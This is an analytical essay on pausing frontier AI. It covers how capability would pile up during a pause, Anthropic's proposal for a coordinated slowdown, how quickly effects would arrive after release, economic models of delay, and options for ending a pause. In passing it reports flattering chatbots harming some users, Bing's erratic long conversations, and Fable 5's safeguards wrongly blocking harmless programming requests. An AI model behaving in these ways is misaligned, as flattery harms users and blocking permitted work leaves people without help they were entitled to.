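- American research keeps its pace, but Chinese research runs at half speed, perhaps because Chinese developers have no new American models to learn from. Americans gain 16 months of progress.
- Chinese research keeps its pace, but American research falls to 40% of its own. By the end, the Chinese models are about ten months ahead, and lifting the pause gives Americans nothing better than they already have.

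The last version would probably end early. Stein-Perlman notes that very strict American rules could make American laboratories irrelevant, or drive them to try to leave, unless the government soon reversed the policy. Alarm about a foreign lead is also one of the likelier reasons a government would drop a pause in a day, so foreign progress can both shrink the stored capability and make its release more sudden.

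Only a worldwide pause would keep leakage low, but it would also cut off every developer's revenue at once.

### Anthropic's proposal for a coordinated slowdown

On 4 June 2026, five days before it released Fable 5, Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. It expected to join a pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Such a pause would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and an agreement on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides.

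The proposal is about development, so it resembles a training pause more than a deployment pause. If it worked, there would be few better models to release when it ended. But chips would still improve, so the arguments about hardware overhang would apply.

Critics doubted the proposal's motive and practicality. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public three days earlier, and Fudan University reports suspicions that the company wanted to protect its lead or its valuation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that Anthropic's evidence showed faster programming under human supervision, which is very different from AI that improves itself. METR's later findings weaken that objection because they concern the overall pace of progress, but they don't show that the models can work without people. The release of Fable 5 was consistent with the proposal's terms because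 no other laboratory had agreed to stop.

Hahn, in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, notes that Anthropic did not say what researchers would have to achieve before development could resume. This omission bears directly on jumps in capability, because a pause without agreed exit conditions could drag on, or it could end abruptly when one participant lost patience.

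A pause in training would also be hard to verify. Anthropic admits that developers can hide a training run far more easily than a country can hide missile silos. Hahn adds that nuclear arms control worked by managing deployment and never paused research in physics. A ban on selling AI models would be easier to check than a ban on training them, because a company can't secretly offer a product to millions of customers. Governments that wanted a slowdown but couldn't verify a pause in training might therefore settle for a pause in deployment, which would let finished models pile up.

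### Low, middle and high values of s

The table applies the formula to a two-year worldwide deployment pause. It assumes no leakage, no gap at the start and full release at the end, so it gives the largest jump for each value of s. The last column converts the result into years of progress at the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, assuming the pace before the pause was twice that.

| s | What happens to research | Jump, in years at the pace just before the pause | Jump, in years at the 2024–25 pace |
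|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Funding dries up and staff leave | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 1 | Early gains offset later losses | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | AI doubles the speed of research again | 4 | 8 |

The low value of s has the most historical support. European companies cut their research on genetically modified crops, and wartime production records suggest an s of about 0.5. But s would be as low as 0.4 only if investors lost confidence early. Gene therapy companies cut their patent filings by less than a third after setbacks in their field, and AI developers start with far more money.

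The middle value is one, meaning that research keeps its normal pace on average. This would happen if freed chips and better tools made research 30% faster in the first year, and shortages of money and new chips made it 30% slower in the second. These percentages are guesses, because no laboratory has gone through such a pause, but the reserves and the size of the one-off gain in computing power make the pattern plausible. If the pause has a firm end date, this value seems the most likely of the three.

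The high value is based on METR's finding that one company's pace roughly doubled within about a year, and on there being no clear limit so far. But that doubling happened while revenue was rising fast and computing power was tripling every year, and the estimate for all developers together was only 1.4. Forecasts have been too low before, though. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

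If the middle case continued into a third year, with research at 30% of its old pace, that year would add less than four months of progress at the old pace to the stored capability. If AI took over most of the research while funding lasted, the third year could add more than the first two combined.

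## How abruptly would AI's effects arrive once a pause ended, and would that be worse than steady release?

If research keeps its pace through a two-year deployment pause, the public could gain two years of AI progress on the day the pause ends. The effects would take longer to appear, some much longer than others. A programmer could start using the new models that afternoon, while a hospital might spend years working out how to use them safely.

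### How fast people could get the new models

People reach AI models through apps and websites they already use, so a developer can offer a finished model to millions of people within days. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July 2026, users of its own services worldwide got it back the same day.

Computing power limits how much each of those people can do. Suppose a company's chips can answer a billion requests a day with its old model, and the new model needs four times the computing power per request. The same chips can then answer only 250 million, so the company has to ration access through prices or usage limits, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Even if companies moved their research chips back to serving customers, demand for models two years ahead of the old ones might exceed what the chips could handle. The customers who could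 pay most would then get most of the early benefit.

### Why the effects might take decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Researchers first have to invent a method, then companies have to turn it into products, people and firms have to adopt those products, and organisations, laws and habits have to change around them. A sudden improvement at the first stage does not speed up the others.

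Electricity did little to raise American factories' productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The large gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also required them to hire, train and manage workers differently.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is following the same pattern. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are more than two years old, but a large gap between having AI and using it well remains. In *Ending the Capability Overhang*, published in January 2026, OpenAI reported that the gap was widening as AI became capable of longer and more complicated tasks. OpenAI's *The next chapter for AI in the EU* adds that people in leading countries use three times as much computing power as people in lagging ones. heise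 online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* notes that OpenAI can't see how much people use other companies' models, and that its figures don't show that heavier use makes anyone more productive.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples shows how quickly use can change. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" model, which reasons at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose such a model on any given day. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI launched GPT-5, which switched to a thinking model automatically when a question seemed to need it. Users hadn't needed to learn anything new, because they no longer had to choose the model themselves.

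Other critics expect AI itself to remove many of the obstacles. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the debate, suggests that AI might adapt itself to a job, whereas employers had to reorganise jobs around earlier technologies. A few fast-moving companies or countries might also outcompete cautious ones and force them to follow. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to make today's assumptions about its limits irrelevant.

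Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a better model can't shorten a drug trial or reform a government agency, but they concede that self-improving AI would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. Even *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a hostile essay on the forum LessWrong, credits them with good points about slow adoption, particularly where safety matters.

Their argument applies less well to the end of a pause than to the first arrival of a technology. If the pause covered only new models, companies would spend two years learning to use the old ones and building software around them. Most of the slow work would then be done, and they could switch to a better model by changing a setting. If the pause also took existing models off the market, companies would abandon those systems and later have to rebuild them, so the effects would arrive more slowly.

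### Which effects would come first

Co-invention is economists' term for the new processes and skills that an organisation has to develop before a technology pays off. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb show its importance by revisiting a study of 86,879 American business sites in 2000. Email and web browsing needed little expertise, and sites outside the big cities were slightly more likely to use them, probably because remote businesses gained most from cheap communication. Complex systems, such as software for managing customer relations, were more common in big cities, where it was easier to find people who could make them work.

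Programming would probably change first after a pause, because software engineers already work with AI and can often check its work by running the program. Reviewing the extra code would still take them time.

Cyberattacks could also increase within days. Kapoor and Narayanan accept in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Defenders often have to go through it. A software company might use the new model to find and fix a flaw in an afternoon, but thousands of schools and hospitals would then have to install the fix.

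Defenders have some advantages, including better access to the systems they are testing. For years, automated tools have been finding software flaws faster than people can. Anyone could download many of them, and they became a standard part of cyber defence. But defenders have not always kept up. When malicious programs began spreading by themselves across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

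Persuasion needs even less preparation, since a fraudster or a political campaign can use existing phone lines and social media accounts. It is uncertain how much more persuasive AI would be, and Narayanan and Kapoor predict that it won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But even if AI were no better at deception than a skilled fraudster, it could do great damage because it could hold a million conversations at once.

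Medicine would change more slowly. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is little help to a doctor who hasn't yet recognised the disease. A more capable model might avoid that mistake, but hospitals would still have to test it on their own patients.

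Doctors have adopted simple uses of AI much faster than serious ones. By 2024 most American doctors in one survey used AI, but that included having it transcribe dictated notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. Electronic medical records took several years to save hospitals money. Agrawal and colleagues describe research finding that, six years after adopting them, hospitals in places with few health-technology workers still had substantially higher costs and little benefit.

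Public services can take even longer to adopt new technology, because a government office may need new funding, new legal powers and agreement from other agencies. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

Some of the most worrying uses of AI need the least preparation, so cyberattacks and fraud could surge in the first weeks after a pause, years before most of the gains in medicine and public services.

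### Why a jump could be worse than steady release

People learn to handle a technology partly from its small failures. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to exchange more than a few messages with it. This embarrassed the company but did little harm. In 2010, automated trading probably contributed to a brief stock market crash, and regulators responded with new limits on trading. If two years of AI progress were released at once, the public would never use the weaker models whose mistakes could have served as warnings.

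OpenAI's Sam Altman argued for gradual release in the 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Altman wrote that releasing a series of steadily stronger systems gives people and governments time to understand them, adapt the economy and write rules. In Altman's view, society can then work out what it wants while the stakes are still fairly low. OpenAI earns money from each release, so it would have reason to favour this policy even if the argument were weak.

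But OpenAI's experience supports the argument. In January 2026, OpenAI recalled being shocked by how quickly people adopted ChatGPT, then a fairly simple chatbot, and by the creative uses they found for it. If its developers could not predict how people would use it, internal tests are unlikely to reveal all the ways people would use a model two years ahead of anything the public had used.

Outside experts have not predicted AI's effects much better. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the popularity of AI companions, and the mental harm that flattering chatbots did to some users, surprised most observers. Many people had expected AI to be used to manipulate elections, which had not happened by September 2025. If regulators had to prepare for a jump using forecasts alone, they would probably prepare for some of the wrong harms.

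After a long pause, a sudden release would also force employers, schools and banks to decide within the same month whether to use several years' worth of new AI abilities. In the 1990s people got used to the internet while computers were expensive and connections slow, and many tried it at work or at a friend's house years before they had it at home. Narayanan and Kapoor first dismissed the feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast as a bias. They now think it has a real cause, because new AI abilities become available to everyone immediately and people constantly have to decide whether to use them.

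They might also have little warning, since only the laboratories would have seen the new models. A bank, for example, could hardly prepare for a kind of fraud that nobody outside a laboratory had seen.

### What holding a model back can achieve

Withholding a model gives defenders time if they can use it first, as Anthropic's partners did in Project Glasswing. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could help in this way. But they think restricting release can gain only a few months, because models that anyone can download are months behind the best closed ones. They would rather spend money on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. That includes paying experts to find flaws in software used by schools and hospitals, and screening orders for synthetic DNA that could help someone make a biological weapon.

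They also warn that if society relied mainly on restrictions, one breakthrough that made powerful models cheap to train could defeat them, and the damage would be greater "when the dam eventually breaks". This is a stronger argument against wasting a pause than against having one. A jump at the end would do less harm if hospitals had spent two years fixing their systems, but it could do more if they had assumed that the pause was protecting them.

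The writer Derek Thompson thinks AI may justify stronger measures, including government bans on selling products that are too dangerous. He points out that AI can develop abilities its developers did not expect. Kapoor and Narayanan object that such bans mainly restrict companies that have not harmed anyone. They add that an effective ban would also have to cover downloadable models, which could give the government lasting control over what people may publish. That is a serious drawback, but a worldwide pause that did cover downloadable models would gain as much time as the pause lasted, not just a few months.

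Holding models back also gives safety researchers more time to study them, although less than it might seem. By the end of the pause, researchers would have had almost two years to study the first model finished during it, but might have had only weeks to study a laboratory's newest and best model. The delay would improve safety much more if companies released the older models first.

### Two economic models of when to wait

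Economists disagree about whether society should delay AI to learn about its dangers. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) describe an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology is dangerous, but each year without a disaster makes danger seem less likely. If it does turn out to be dangerous, some industries will be unable to switch back, and the more capable the technology has become, the more damage it will do.

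An industry should switch when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × the lasting loss if it can't switch back

Here μ is the current estimate of the chance that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which disaster would strike if it is, and η is the chance that an industry could not switch back. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and more industries meet the condition.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the industries using the new technology could not switch back to the old one. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. By their formula, only about 3% of industries should have switched to the new technology after 20 years, but nearly 80% should have after 40.

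If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, it is best to take even longer, almost 60 years. Faster improvement makes a possible disaster more damaging, and a short delay gives up little compared with the much larger benefits still to come. Companies on their own would move too fast, because other people would bear part of the damage. The number of years means little, since nobody knows the true values of μ, λ or η, but the argument for caution does not depend on the exact figures.

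The answer depends on how people learn about the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. They do so mainly for simplicity, but add that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans considers the case in which people discover harm only by using AI.

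Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but has a 26% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4. One period of use is then worth 1 − 0.26 × 4 = −0.04 on average, so a government that could learn nothing from using AI would reject it.

Now suppose using AI everywhere in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, and the government can withdraw it if it is. The average loss in the first period is still 0.04, but the second period has a 74% chance of bringing a benefit of 1. If the government values the second period at 90% of the first, the expected total is 0.9 × 0.74 − 0.04, or about 0.63. It should therefore allow AI at once, even though it expects a small loss in the first period.

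If the government can't withdraw AI, its best policy is to allow roughly half of the possible use in the first period. That gives the government a reasonable chance of discovering harm without exposing everyone to it.

The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best amount of early use in Gans's model. Optimists are governments that would allow AI even if they could learn nothing more, and pessimists are those that would not.

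| How people learn about harm | If AI can be withdrawn | If AI can't be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Only by using it | More early use | Less for optimists, often more for pessimists |
| In the laboratory, over time | No change | Less for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Both ways of learning matter for AI. Anthropic discovered Mythos Preview's skill at cyberattack without releasing the model to the public. But laboratory tests can't show how millions of people will change their behaviour. Gans gives the example of schools, where AI might discourage students by making their work harder to assess, but might also help them in the long run by tutoring them individually. Only experience in schools could show which effect is larger.

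During a deployment pause, developers could keep learning in the laboratory but not from public use. Later mistakes would also do more damage. Gans assumes that AI is equally damaging in both periods, while Acemoglu and Lensman assume that its potential damage grows with its abilities. If both are partly right, people would still have to learn some lessons from use after a pause, but with much more powerful models.

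This is a good reason to release models gradually when a developer can withdraw them, as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. It is a much weaker reason to publish downloadable models with dangerous skills, since nobody can recall the copies. Even models that a developer can withdraw may have lasting effects. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to stop using chatbots once they depend on them, even if the chatbots harm students' learning.

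### Ways of ending a pause

How a government ends a pause affects the size of the jump and who benefits first. The table assumes that a worldwide pause has lasted two years and that research has continued at the same pace.

| How the pause ends | Largest single step for the public | Who gets a head start |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | Two years of progress | Developers with the best models ready, and customers who can pay most |
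| When a model passes safety tests | Up to about two years | The first developer to pass |
| Under a rising ceiling | Eight months in the example below | Nobody by much, since rivals can match the ceiling |
| With licences for each use | About two years, at different times in different industries | Industries that the government considers low-risk |
| With trusted users first | About two years, after a delay | The users chosen by developers or officials |

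If a pause had a fixed end date, hospitals and banks would know how long they had to prepare. But developers rushing to finish their best models by that day might cut safety tests short. The date may also be postponed, since legislators often extend temporary rules.

Safety conditions make the timing harder to predict. If a single decision frees every developer at once, the public could get the whole jump in capability with little notice. If each model has to pass its own test, weaker models may qualify earlier, so the gains would arrive in smaller steps. One developer might then have the market to itself for several months, which would give it a strong reason to design models to pass the test. Regulators would also need tests that can still distinguish between strong models, and Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer can.

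Under a rising ceiling, the government limits how capable a released model may be and raises that limit in stages. Suppose it allows developers to release eight months' worth of progress every four months while research continues at its old pace. The first release reduces the two-year backlog to 16 months. Research then adds four months to the backlog before each later release, which removes eight. The fifth release, 16 months after the first, clears the backlog, and no release delivers more than eight months of progress.

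Developers could also begin with the models their safety teams had studied longest. The leading company would lose some of its advantage, because any rival with a model at the ceiling could compete with it. It could still use its stronger models internally, so it might object to the ceiling less than its competitors would expect. Measurement is again the difficulty, because a government can't enforce a ceiling on ability if it can't measure it.

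Acemoglu and Lensman propose something close to licences by use, which they call a regulatory sandbox. Industries where AI could do little harm would be free to use it, while the others would have to wait until a set date. They prove that some policy of this kind is always better than no regulation in a simple version of their model.

But uses of a general AI model are harder to separate than industries in an economic model. An accountant and a criminal could subscribe to the same service, so developers would need safeguards that detect what each was trying to do. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to do this, but they mistakenly blocked some harmless programming requests. Companies would also lobby for their own industries to get access first.

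Trusted users can find problems before everyone else gets a model, much as early holders of drone waivers did with difficult flights. If they are software companies, they can fix flaws before attackers get the same tools, so the eventual jump does less damage even if it is just as large. But trusted users also gain months of practice that their competitors lack. Writing for OpenAI, Osborne (2026) argues in *How countries can end the capability overhang* that countries making the most of AI could pull ahead in ways that are hard for others to reverse. If so, governments would need to limit how long the trusted stage could last and include more than the largest companies of a few rich countries.

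Governments could combine these methods. They might raise the ceiling for the public every four months and give each new model to hospitals, banks and software companies four months before its public release, on condition that these organisations used it only for defence. The defenders would then always have a model one release newer than any attacker who had to rely on the public models.
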